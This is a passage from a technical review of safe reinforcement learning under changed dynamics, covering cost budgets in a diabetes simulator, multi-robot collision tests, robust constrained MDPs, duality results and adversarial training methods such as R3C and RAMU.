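The algorithms trained on a cost function rather than on time in range or the risk index. The cost rises as glucose moves outside 70 to 180, with steeper penalties for severe lows and highs. It also penalizes glucose that is rising above 160 or falling quickly, so it can be positive while the patient is still in range. The budget was 100 per one-day episode.

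This budget is much looser than the clinical targets. For glucose held steady between 180 and 250 mg/dL, the published formula reduces to

$$c=0.35\times\frac{G-180}{50}$$

per five-minute step. A patient held at 225 mg/dL all day would incur a cost of 0.315 at each of 288 steps, or about 91 in total. That is within the budget, although the patient would spend no time at all in the safe range.

A poor clinical result on a new patient therefore does not prove that the policy exceeded its cost budget. Kwon and colleagues give a risk index below 5 and a time in range above 80% as examples of safety requirements. In their main table, all seven working algorithms meet both requirements on the training patient and miss both on the unseen patients. Cost and the risk index rose together across their trained policies, so the cost probably rose on the unseen patients too. But for those patients they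 report clinical outcomes instead of cost, so readers cannot calculate the overshoot.

The clinical measures are the ones that matter to a doctor, but they are a weak test of constrained training because they don't distinguish between two failures. A poor result could mean that the policy exceeded its budget under new dynamics, or that it stayed within a budget that never required good treatment.

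### More robots in the same space

A robot's environment also changes when more robots share it. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots to reach goals without colliding. Ground robots trained among three obstacles and drones among six. The policies were then tested with as many as 21 robots or obstacles on a map of the same size. Going from 3 robots to 21 raises the number of pairs that could collide from 3 to 210.

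One study compared its method with three learned alternatives by *safety rate*, the share of robots that stay safe for the whole run. MAPPO-Lagrangian uses Lagrangian training, InforMARL subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, and DGPPO learns a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones. The safety rates of all three alternatives fell as the number of robots grew, and the methods often failed completely.

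Part of this fall would happen even if the policies generalized perfectly. Suppose a robot has an independent 1% chance of colliding with any given other robot during a run. It stays safe 98% of the time with two others on the map, but only 82% of the time with twenty. The policy handles each encounter as well as before, but there are ten times as many. Showing that the policy itself has become worse would require the collision rate per encounter, or a comparison with a policy trained in the larger crowd.

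The method that Guo and colleagues propose kept its safety rate close to 100% in the same tests, so the crowded maps did not make collisions unavoidable. It learns only where each robot should head next. A fixed controller then computes the movement, and requires a distance between two robots of at least

$$r_{\text{safe}}+d_0+\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the basic safety distance, $d_0$ is a constant margin, $v$ is the speed at which they are approaching each other and $a$ is how hard they can brake. Doubling the approach speed quadruples the braking distance in the last term. The controller calculates this rule afresh for the nearest robots and obstacles, so a larger crowd does not require it to have learned anything new.

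That success does not extend to constraints a policy has to learn. The fixed controller needs a model of how the robot moves, along with the positions and speeds of its neighbors. One condition of its mathematical guarantee, which is harder to meet in a crowd, is that a robot moving in two dimensions has at most two constraints at their limit at once. A robot hemmed in on three sides breaks that condition. Guo and colleagues attribute the violations during training, which were under 2%, to discrete time steps, neighbors left out of the calculation and limited observation.

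The same safety rate per robot also makes a collision more likely in a larger team. If each robot independently stays safe in 99% of runs, a team of three avoids all collisions in 97% of runs, but a team of 21 does so in only 81%. A warehouse operator who has to stop all work after any collision would care about the team's rate.

### What the test environments vary and report

| Test environment | What changes after training | Safety measure | Compared with the trained budget? |
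|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite, as used by Mankowitz and colleagues | One physical parameter at a time | Average overshoot | Yes |
| Diabetes simulator of Kwon and colleagues | Many hidden body traits at once | Time in range, risk index, rates of low and high glucose | No |
| Navigation tasks of Guo and colleagues | Number of robots or obstacles | Share of robots safe for the whole run | No |

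If researchers change one parameter at a time, they can plot cost against that parameter and see where the policy first exceeds its budget. Changing many parameters together is closer to real deployment, but makes it hard to tell which change caused the violation. For example, a diabetes policy might fail because a new patient is more sensitive to insulin or absorbs food more slowly, and researchers can't tell which from an average over nine patients.

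The Real-World RL suite adjusts how strict a constraint is with a *safety coefficient*, which runs from 0, where violations come easily, to 1, where they are rare. Mankowitz and colleagues fixed it at 0.3 and then chose budgets that a policy could meet while still solving the task. This is why the quadruped's budget is as high as 0.7, which would allow a joint to be outside its permitted range on 70% of steps if each such step costs 1. The suite includes other constraints for the quadruped, such as limits on foot force and on tipping over, but these experiments test only one constraint per machine, and none concerns falling.

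### Designing a sound test

The held-out conditions should cover the plausible variation in the robot or patient population, and researchers should fix them before seeing results. It also helps to separate conditions inside the training range from those outside it, because an average over both mixes tests of very different difficulty. For example, Mankowitz and colleagues trained their robust policies on thigh lengths from 0.17 to 0.225. Four of the nine held-out thigh lengths lie within that range, but every held-out torso is longer than any torso used in training.

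When Kwon and colleagues tested their shield on patients who ignored some of the recommendations, they tried four strengths for each algorithm and reported the one with the highest average time in range. Choosing the strength from the test results makes those results look better than they should, since an engineer in practice would have to choose it beforehand.

Each environment needs its own cost figure, because very different policies can have the same average. With a budget of 0.1, a mean overshoot of 0.18 across ten environments could come from a policy that overshoots by 0.18 in all of them, or from one that meets its budget in eight and breaks the constraint at every step in the other two. An engineer could deploy the second policy if the two bad environments were easy to recognize and avoid. Reporting the share of environments over budget, along with the worst one, would distinguish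 these cases.

Noise biases the worst measured cost upward. Suppose the true cost is exactly 0.1 in all ten environments and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.13, which looks like a 30% overshoot. Running fresh episodes in the environment that came out worst removes this bias.

Confirming that the violation rate per episode is low takes many episodes. After $n$ independent episodes without a violation, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that it is under 1% therefore takes about 300 episodes without a violation in each environment.

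Running more episodes can't compensate for too few seeds, because it measures the same trained policies more precisely without showing how another training run would turn out. In the diabetes study, RCPO's time in range on the training patient has a standard deviation of 6.1 points across three seeds. The 95% confidence interval for its average therefore extends about 15 points either way, so judging by the two averages alone, RCPO's loss of 8.9 points could be chance. FOCOPS has a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives an interval of about 1 point either way, far smaller than its loss of 12.7. Comparing each trained policy's results on the training patient with its own results on the unseen patients would remove some of the variation between seeds. All seven working algorithms did worse on the unseen patients, which is stronger evidence than any single loss, although they share the same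 patients and so are not seven independent experiments.

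## Can constraints be guaranteed for a whole set of possible dynamics?

An experiment can only show how a policy behaves under the conditions somebody chose to test. A *robust constrained MDP* instead requires the policy to meet its budget under every member of a set of possible dynamics, the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} C_p(\pi)\le d.$$

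*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) proposed this formulation partly for moving policies from a simulator to the real world. If the real dynamics belong to $\mathcal{P}$, a policy that meets the constraint stays within its budget on the real system, even without prior testing there. But the formulation has separate worst cases for return and cost, which makes it much harder to solve than an ordinary CMDP.

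### A fast action, a slow action and three models

Suppose a robot chooses once between a fast action and a slow one. It either reaches its goal, hits a hazard, or does neither. The designer has three models of what might happen:

| Model | Fast: reaches goal | Fast: hits hazard | Slow: reaches goal | Slow: hits hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ (nominal) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $P_2$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
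| $P_3$ | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |

The budget allows a hazard probability of 0.1. Let $x$ be the probability that the policy goes fast. Under $P_1$, the robot reaches its goal with probability $0.5+0.4x$ and hits the hazard with probability $0.1x$. A policy trained on $P_1$ alone therefore always goes fast, which meets the budget exactly. Under $P_2$, the same policy hits the hazard with probability 0.3, three times the budget.

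If the budget must hold under all three models, $x$ can be at most one third, because the hazard probability is highest under $P_2$, at $0.3x$. If the designer still measures reward under $P_1$, the best policy goes fast one time in three. The guarantee lowers the chance of reaching the goal under $P_1$ from 0.9 to 0.633.

The full robust problem also takes the worst case for reward, which is $P_3$. There the chance of reaching the goal is $0.5-0.1x$, so the best policy never goes fast. It reaches the goal half the time and never hits the hazard. The further loss from 0.633 to 0.5 comes from guarding against low reward, not from the constraint, since the budget would have allowed some fast runs.

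No single model is worst for both reward and safety. $P_2$ is the most dangerous, but going fast under $P_2$ improves the chance of reaching the goal. $P_3$ is worst for reward but has the lowest hazard probability of the three.

### Choosing the set

Most theoretical work replaces a short list of models with a region around the nominal dynamics $p^\circ$. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, write the set for each state and action as

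$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\{\,p : D(p,\;p^\circ(\cdot|s,a))\le\beta\,\},$$

where $D$ measures how far two next-state distributions differ and $\beta$ is the radius. Different choices of $D$ protect against different errors.

A total variation set lets up to $\beta$ of the probability move from any outcome to any other. If the fast action's nominal hazard probability is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the worst-case probability is 0.3. In a *contamination* set, the nominal dynamics apply with probability $1-\beta$, and anything can happen with probability $\beta$. For the same numbers, the worst-case probability is $0.8\times 0.1+0.2=0.28$.

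The *Kullback–Leibler* (KL) divergence, $\sum p\ln(p/p^\circ)$, measures change relative to the nominal probability. If the nominal hazard probability is 0.1, the set needs a radius of about 0.15 to include a probability of 0.3. An outcome with zero probability in the simulator has zero probability throughout the set, whatever the radius. If the simulated robot never falls, the guarantee therefore does not cover falls.

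A Wasserstein set accounts for how far probability moves. Dynamics in which a foot always lands 1 mm from its predicted position are as far from the nominal dynamics as those in which it lands 10 cm away one time in a hundred and exactly as predicted otherwise. This suits small physical errors, but a radius large enough to include rare, large errors also includes constant small ones.

Data can determine the radius. Russel and colleagues limit the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance, to

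$$\psi_{s,a}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{s,a}}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

where $n_{s,a}$ is the number of recorded transitions from that state and action, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the true dynamics lie outside the set. For ten states, five actions, $\delta=0.1$ and 100 transitions, the radius is 0.51. The worst case can then move about a quarter of the probability at every step. Reducing that to 1% would take about 66,000 transitions for every state and action.

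### Rectangular sets and robust Bellman operators

These sets are all *(s,a)-rectangular*, which means that the worst-case distribution for one state and action places no restriction on the distribution for any other. Their main advantage is that the worst case becomes easy to compute. Let $V_r(s)$ and $V_c(s)$ be the worst-case return and cost of a policy from state $s$. They satisfy

$$V_r(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V_r(s')\Big],$$

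$$V_c(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V_c(s')\Big].$$

The right-hand sides are the *robust Bellman operators* for reward and cost. An algorithm can start from any guess and apply the operator repeatedly, and each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The algorithm searches over one next-state distribution at a time rather than over complete sets of dynamics. For a total variation set, the cost operator moves probability $\beta$ from the next states with the lowest future cost to the one with the highest.

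Without such structure, even approximating the worst-case cost of a fixed policy is NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. This means that no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, unlike in an ordinary MDP, the best policy for a general set may need to remember the whole history, because earlier transitions are evidence about which dynamics apply.

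### Why Lagrangian training is harder here

Under one fixed model, a Lagrangian algorithm can subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward at each step and solve an ordinary unconstrained problem with the combined reward. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) points out that this fails for worst-case values, because the dynamics that give the lowest reward may differ from those that give the highest cost.

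In the three-model example with $\lambda=1$, always going fast has a worst-case reward of 0.4 and a worst-case cost of 0.3, for a combined value of 0.1. An algorithm that combines reward and cost before looking for the worst model gets 0.8 under $P_1$, 0.3 under $P_2$ and 0.35 under $P_3$. The lowest of these, 0.3, overestimates the value of going fast because the worst reward and the worst cost occur under different models.

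Zhang and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. Many planning methods are *greedy*, meaning that at each state they choose the action with the best estimated immediate and future value. No Bellman operator for robust return and robust cost combined can both allow greedy choices and be guaranteed to converge to the right value in every problem.

Russel and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using one model for both quantities. They argue that reward and cost come from the same run in reality, so a designer can choose whichever worst case matters more. Their listed algorithm uses the model that is worst for reward. In the example it would train on $P_3$, which happens to be safe because the slow action is better there. But if the slow action reached the goal only 30% of the time, $P_3$ would still be worst for reward, and a policy trained on it would always choose the fast action.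 The hazard probability would then be 0.05 in training and 0.3 under $P_2$.

Wang and colleagues make a different objection, that this algorithm ignores how the worst-case dynamics change with the policy. Kitamura and colleagues' 2026 paper suggests that this omission matters less than using one model for both values, because holding the worst-case model fixed gives the correct gradient of the worst-case value where that model is unique.

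### Does strong duality hold?

A constrained problem has *strong duality* if the best value that Lagrangian training can reach equals the best value of any policy that satisfies the constraint. Ordinary CMDPs have this property under mild conditions. Plotting every policy's cost against its return gives a convex region, with no dents in its edge. Each value of $\lambda$ selects the point where a line of a certain slope touches the edge, so every point on the edge can be reached with some $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues showed that this argument fails for worst-case values, because it relies on a set of state visits that may not be convex.

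*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), gives an example in which strong duality fails. One can picture it as a robot that earns 1 for every step at its workstation but must go for inspection often enough. At each step at work, the robot tries to leave with probability $x$. An attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the robot returns to work after one step at inspection. Each inspection scores 1, and the constraint sets a minimum for the discounted total of these scores, with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5. Writing constraints as minimums is a common convention in this literature.

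Return is lowest when every attempt is most likely to succeed, and the inspection score is lowest when it is least likely to. The two worst cases are

$$\text{return}=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad \text{inspection score}=\frac{2x}{8+x}.$$

If the score must be at least 0.1, the best choice is $x\approx 0.42$, with a return of 1.727. Lagrangian training cannot converge to this policy, because the best response is never to leave for any multiplier below about 2.45 and always to try for any multiplier above it. The best value from the Lagrangian is 1.755, which is higher than any policy of this kind can achieve within the constraint.

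Ma and colleagues report a much larger duality gap of 21/22, but they calculate it for a required score of 1. No policy in their example can guarantee a score above 2/9, so that problem has no solution. Their conclusion that strong duality can fail still holds for a required score of 0.1, where the gap is 0.027.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, prove that strong duality holds, because they draw one policy at random at the start of each episode and use it throughout. Suppose the robot always tries to leave in 45% of episodes and never tries to in the other 55%. Its average inspection score is $0.45\times 2/9=0.1$, and its average return is $0.55\times 2+0.45\times 16/11=1.755$. This return equals the value that Lagrangian training predicted.

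Under fixed dynamics, a policy that randomizes at every step could match such a mixture. Here no single value of $x$ matches both the mixture's return, which needs $x\approx 0.37$, and its inspection score, which needs $x\approx 0.42$, because the two worst cases use different dynamics. Both papers' conclusions are correct for the policies they consider. Zhang and colleagues also require *Slater's condition*, meaning that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin.

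The mixture satisfies the constraint only on average across episodes. In 55% of episodes, the robot has no chance of being inspected. If a fleet operator drew a policy once for each robot and never redrew it, more than half the fleet would never go for inspection.

### The epigraph method

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, by Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), shows that Lagrangian training can fail even if strong duality holds. At some policies, the gradient for improving the objective cancels the gradient for reducing the constraint cost, so training stops even though a much better policy exists. In their example, the combined objective at such a policy is worse than its best value by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$, or about 18.6 for $\gamma=0.99$.

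Their alternative, the *epigraph* method, never adds the two gradients. It fixes a target return $y$ and looks for a policy that minimizes

$$\max\Big\{\,y-\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}J_p(\pi),\;\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}C_p(\pi)-d\,\Big\}.$$

The first term is the shortfall from the target, and the second is the amount by which the worst-case cost exceeds the budget. Each update reduces whichever is larger. If the algorithm reduces the maximum of the two to zero, the target is achievable within the budget, and the algorithm tries a higher target. Otherwise it tries a lower one.

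In the three-model example with reward measured under $P_1$, a reward target of 0.6 requires $x=0.25$, which gives a worst-case hazard probability of 0.075, within budget. A target of 0.7 requires $x=0.5$, which raises that probability to 0.15 and exceeds the budget. A target of 0.65 also exceeds the budget, but 0.625 stays within it, and halving the interval further leads to a target of 0.633.

The 2024 paper claimed that this procedure comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ robust policy evaluations. An erratum now states that this main result is incorrect. The proof assumed that a policy is the best one if no small change improves it. Kitamura and colleagues' 2026 paper disproves this with a counterexample that has three states, two actions and two possible dynamics. One policy in it has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change raises that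 cost, yet another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1.

The 2026 paper also proves that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard, even with (s,a)-rectangular dynamics. The proof uses many cost functions, so it doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm for a single budget. The epigraph method remains a reasonable heuristic. If its search gets stuck, it may wrongly reject an achievable target and settle for a lower return, or fail to find any policy within budget. But if the set is rectangular, a designer can still compute the worst-case cost of any policy the method finds, and reject the policy before deployment if it exceeds the budget.

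### What the algorithms guarantee

Two other algorithms work on the policy directly, without a multiplier. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) extends CPO's trust-region approach from a single model to the worst case over an uncertainty set. Each iteration first improves the worst-case return within a small neighborhood of the current policy, then moves the result back toward policies that meet the constraint in the worst case. Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, checks the constraint at each iteration. If the policy violates it by more than a tolerance, the update reduces the violation. Otherwise, RRPO tries to improve the return and records the best acceptable policy so far.

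| Algorithm | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Russel and colleagues, 2020 | Convergence to a local solution, asserted without a full proof | One model serves as the worst case for both reward and cost |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Convergence to a stationary point that satisfies the constraint across the set | Some policy has a margin $\zeta$; multiplier at most $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$ |
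| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Near-optimal mixture of policies | Contamination set, fail state, Slater's condition, small errors in evaluation |
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | Bounds on worst-case return improvement and constraint violation at each iteration | Small policy updates; worst-case dynamics found for each policy |
| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | Return and constraint within $O(1/\sqrt{T})+O(c)$ after $T$ iterations | Accurate evaluation; every state visited often enough in the worst case |

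The 2026 counterexample shows that a policy can be a stationary point, where gradient steps no longer change it, without being a good policy. Sun and colleagues' bounds limit the violation at each iteration but do not by themselves make it zero. In large state spaces, their method has to search for the worst-case dynamics by gradient descent, and if the search misses them, the method underestimates the cost.

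Zhang and colleagues avoid the conflict between the worst case for reward and the worst case for the constraints by choosing a set of dynamics for which the two coincide. They use contamination and assume a *fail state*, such as being off the race track, where the car stays forever and earns neither reward nor credit toward its constraints. Jumping to that state is the worst outcome for both. The robust value becomes an ordinary value with a smaller discount factor, $\gamma(1-\beta)$, so standard greedy methods work again. In a car-racing experiment, they reduced the discount factor in training from 0.95 to as little as 0.90. The lowest value halves the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, from 20 steps to 10.

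This solution is efficient because it leaves out most of the physics. It assigns every action the same extra chance $\beta$ of failure, whether the car is braking gently or cornering at its limit. Training with this set can make the policy give more weight to the near future, but it doesn't favor actions that are less sensitive to friction or steering errors.

RRPO has the most explicit complexity result. Its error includes an $O(c)$ term that more samples cannot reduce, where $c$ is the largest total variation distance between any two dynamics in the set. Reducing the rest of the error to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations. For one common type of set, each iteration needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, so the total is about $\varepsilon^{-4}$, and halving this part of the error takes about sixteen times as many samples.

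Ma and colleagues added that term after a discussion with reviewers and other researchers exposed an error in an earlier version. The term weakens the result considerably, because the worst-case constraint violation can also be proportional to $c$. The simulation lemma already gives a bound of this kind for a policy trained only on the nominal dynamics, and they acknowledge that ordinary constrained algorithms should have a similar one. The evidence for preferring RRPO to ordinary training therefore comes from its experiments. In a small grid world, for example, RRPO learned a longer, safer path for a slippery floor, while a non-robust method took the shortest path past the hazards.

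### Dynamics outside the set

Even a perfect solution to the robust problem guarantees the constraint only for the dynamics in the set. Suppose the real floor follows a fourth model, in which going fast hits the hazard half the time. The policy that goes fast one time in three then has a hazard probability of 0.167, two thirds over budget.

A weaker guarantee still holds when the real dynamics are outside the set but close to it. If they are within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of some member at every state and action, then by the simulation lemma the policy exceeds its budget by at most $\gamma\varepsilon c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. A set can therefore be useful without containing every plausible system, as long as it comes close to each one.

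### A set with no feasible policy

Enlarging the set protects against more errors, but it can make the budget impossible to meet. If the slow action's hazard probability under $P_2$ were 0.12, both actions would exceed the budget of 0.1 under that model, so no policy could meet it.

In long tasks, even a very small set can leave no policy that meets the budget. A contamination set with $\beta=0.001$ includes dynamics that knock the walker over with probability 0.001 at each step, whatever it does. If every step after the fall costs 1, an otherwise perfect policy has an expected discounted cost of about 9.0, the same as the earlier robot that could not get up. This is just within the walker's budget of about 10. If $\beta$ rises to 0.0012, the cost is about 10.6 and no policy can meet the budget.

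If the algorithm finds no policy that stays within the cost budget under all the dynamics in the set, one could raise the budget or give the robot a way to get up after a fall. One could also shrink the set, but only with evidence that the excluded dynamics cannot occur. Shrinking it until the algorithm finds a policy would make the guarantee depend on which dynamics are easy to solve for.

### Combinations that no real system produces

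Rectangularity can also add implausible dynamics to a set. Suppose a drone flies through two corridors. An east wind gives it a 20% chance of touching a wall in the first and no chance in the second, while a west wind does the reverse. Either way, the expected number of touches is 0.2. A rectangular set that includes both winds must also include an east wind in the first corridor and a west wind in the second, which raises the expected number of touches to 0.4. With a budget of 0.3, a robust planner would reject the flight, although it is within budget in either wind.

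The same problem arises with a walking robot's mass or leg length, which cannot change according to what the robot is doing. Independence is more realistic for conditions that change during a run, such as patches of ice or gusts of wind. The guarantee for (s,a)-rectangular sets also covers dynamics that vary from step to step within the set, since Wang and colleagues note that the worst such sequence is no worse than the worst fixed dynamics.

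Some sets restrict the combinations more sensibly. In an *s-rectangular* set, the dynamics vary independently between states but can be linked across the actions in one state. An *r-rectangular* set builds the dynamics from a limited number of shared factors, so a change in one factor affects every state and action that depends on it. Efficient methods exist for both when there is no cost constraint. Grand-Clément also discusses sets that limit how many parts of the dynamics can deviate at once, based on the idea that lightning does not strike twice.

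A designer could instead list complete, physically possible models, such as twenty simulators with different masses and floor frictions. Each would keep the same mass throughout a run. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a near-optimal policy for a finite list can be NP-hard even without a constraint. Checking a given policy is much easier, since it takes only one ordinary cost evaluation per model. The designer could therefore train a policy by any method and then check whether it meets the budget in all twenty simulators, up to the sampling error of the evaluations.

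Finally, a designer can require robustness for cost alone and measure reward under the nominal model. In the three-model example, this lets the robot go fast one time in three with the same hazard guarantee. The difficulty with Lagrangian training remains, because reward still comes from $P_1$ while the worst cost comes from $P_2$.

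## Does training against hostile dynamics and actions keep costs within budget?

Exact worst-case planning needs a small state space or a convenient uncertainty set, and a simulated walking robot has neither. Deep reinforcement learning methods therefore approximate the worst case. Some sample it from a few altered simulators or from random changes to the next state. Others train a second neural network, the *adversary*, to do as much harm as it can within a fixed limit. In simulation, these methods usually lower the cost under changed dynamics, by about half in several tests, and often raise the return too, but they rarely keep the cost within budget across the whole test range.

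### R3C step by step

Mankowitz and colleagues' method, Robust Return Robust Constraint (R3C), keeps three copies of the simulator for a walker whose thigh length may vary. One copy uses the nominal thigh length of 0.225, and the other two shorten it to 0.20 and 0.17.

The policy always acts in the nominal simulator. At each step, the algorithm also applies the same action from the same state in every copy, which gives several possible next states. The reward critic evaluates them all and keeps the lowest value, while the cost critic keeps the highest.

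Suppose one step earns a reward of 0.9 at no cost, and the critics give these values for what follows:

| Thigh length | Future return | Future cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 (nominal) | 50 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 48 | 12 |
| 0.17 | 44 | 10 |

With $\gamma=0.99$, the reward critic's target is $0.9+0.99\times 44=44.5$, and the cost critic's is $0.99\times 12=11.9$. The two targets come from different copies, so R3C avoids the error of using a single model as the worst case for both reward and cost. R3C also uses the worst-case cost to update the Lagrange multiplier. With a budget of 10, an estimate of 11.9 raises the multiplier, even though the nominal walker would be within budget.

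Mankowitz and colleagues added this procedure to two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, and tested versions that were robust in reward only or in cost only. These are the averages over all the held-out environments described earlier:

| Worst case applied to | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
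| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making the policy robust only in reward improved the return but left the overshoot almost unchanged. With DMPO, it raised the return by 87 points without measurably improving safety. The worst-case cost critic accounted for nearly all the reduction in overshoot.

R3C roughly halved the average overshoot, but the remaining 0.10 is still large relative to the budgets. Even if the quadruped task overshot by the maximum possible amount, the other five tasks would have to average an overshoot of nearly 0.06, about half their budgets.

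Only 16 of the 55 held-out values fall within the range of the training copies, and none of the shin or torso lengths do. The averages combine values inside and outside that range, so they don't show whether R3C met its budgets inside it. But the test changed the same parameter that had varied in each policy's training, so a walker trained for short thighs, for example, was never tested on a slippery floor.

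### Too cautious in one task, and only one step at a time

On the walker with altered thighs, the robust policies kept their cost so far below the budget that Mankowitz and colleagues thought they might be overcautious.

The multiplier nevertheless stayed above zero. They explain that the policy acts only in the nominal simulator, where it learns to meet the constraint, while the altered copies supply single next states rather than whole runs. Because the policy never walks on shorter legs, it gathers no data that could disprove the violations the cost critic predicts or help it avoid them, so the critic can keep predicting them.

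In principle, one-step changes are enough to account for many bad steps in a row, because the critic's value for each altered next state already includes the worst case for the step after it. But the critic learns only from states that the nominal walker visits. After a hundred steps on short thighs, a walker may be in a crouch that never occurred in training, and the critic's cost estimate for that crouch is a guess. It could be too high, which makes the policy overly cautious, or too low, which leaves it unsafe.

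### RAMU: weighting bad outcomes more heavily

R3C also needs a simulator that an engineer can rebuild with different parameters and restart from any state. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove that requirement. Their method, RAMU, collects data from one environment and alters the recorded transitions afterwards. If the robot moved from $s$ to $s'$, RAMU generates alternatives

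$$\tilde s'=s+(s'-s)(1+x),$$

where $x$ is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each coordinate of the state. A joint that turned by 10 degrees in the data might therefore turn by anything from 8 to 12.

For each recorded step, RAMU draws five alternatives, evaluates them with the critics and sorts them from worst to best. It then takes a weighted average, with weights from a *risk measure* called the Wang transform:

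$$w_i=g\!\left(\tfrac{i}{5}\right)-g\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{5}\right),\qquad g(u)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)+0.75\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The weights come to about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. If the five future costs are 12, 10, 9, 8 and 6, their plain average is 9 and their maximum is 12, while RAMU uses about 10.3.

Queeney and Benosman prove that applying a risk measure across sampled dynamics is equivalent to planning for the worst reweighting of those dynamics, within limits that the risk measure sets. The guarantee covers an average over the reweighted dynamics, not each possible system individually, and it depends on the distribution the designer chooses.

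The RAMU tests used five tasks from the Real-World RL suite, with a budget of 100 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The physical changes were milder than those in the R3C tests. Pole length varied by 25% either way, the quadruped's torso density by 50%, and the walker's torso length by two thirds.

| Training method | Cases within budget | Return relative to standard | Cost relative to standard |
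|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with the Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary over actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

RAMU halved the average cost, but one case in five still exceeded the budget. The share of cases within budget rose by 29 points, and 23 of those points were achieved when the critics averaged over the altered next states without giving bad ones extra weight. This is possibly because averaging over nearby states makes the estimated cost rise before the robot reaches a threshold, so the policy learns to stay farther from it.

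Larger random changes made the policies safer but lowered their return. Queeney and Benosman chose the range above because it gave strong safety without a meaningful loss of reward. They show this comparison on perturbed versions of two of the five tasks, so the choice may have benefited from the test environments.

### An adversary that takes over the robot's actions

The last row of that table comes from *action-robust* training, which Chen Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2019. In Queeney and Benosman's version, a second network, the adversary, is trained to maximize cost and chooses the action on a random 5% of steps, or about 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode. The adversary gets one update for every ten policy updates and does not act during testing.

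Its results are close to RAMU's. It was safer on the two quadruped tasks and less safe on the other three, and its policies earned less reward in the running tasks. The main practical difference is that hostile actions actually happen during training. This is harmless in a simulator, but it rules the method out for a robot that has to learn on hardware.

Hostile actions also have the advantage that the robot experiences their consequences. R3C and RAMU change only what the critics learn, and the robot's training runs stay nominal. With an action adversary, the robot stumbles during training and has to recover, so the critics are trained on states after something has gone wrong.

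### An adversary that chooses the next state

*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) gives the adversary control of the dynamics. For each state and action, a network outputs the probabilities of the next states. The network starts at the nominal dynamics and gradually makes them harder, while a penalty keeps the change within a limit that depends on how much data the designer has for that state and action.

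Bossens checks the limit on randomly chosen states and actions as well as on the states that the robot visits. If training measured the change only in visited states, the adversary could satisfy the limit by steering the robot toward states where its changes are small.

The limit can also be very loose. For a grid of 25 cells and four actions, at 90% confidence, the formula sets no restriction for any state-action pair that appears 12 times or fewer in the data. The adversary could then send the robot anywhere on the grid in one move. Bossens suggests adding constraints that keep the dynamics realistic.

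The adversary chooses a single model to lower reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, so training can miss a more dangerous model. This happens in the earlier three-model example, in the version where the slow action reaches the goal 30% of the time. If the policy always goes fast, the adversary chooses $P_3$ over $P_2$ whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.8. Under $P_3$ the hazard probability is only 0.05, within the budget of 0.1, so $\lambda$ falls to zero and the policy keeps going fast. The same policy hits the hazard 30% of the time under $P_2$, which training never presents but R3C's separate cost critic would find.

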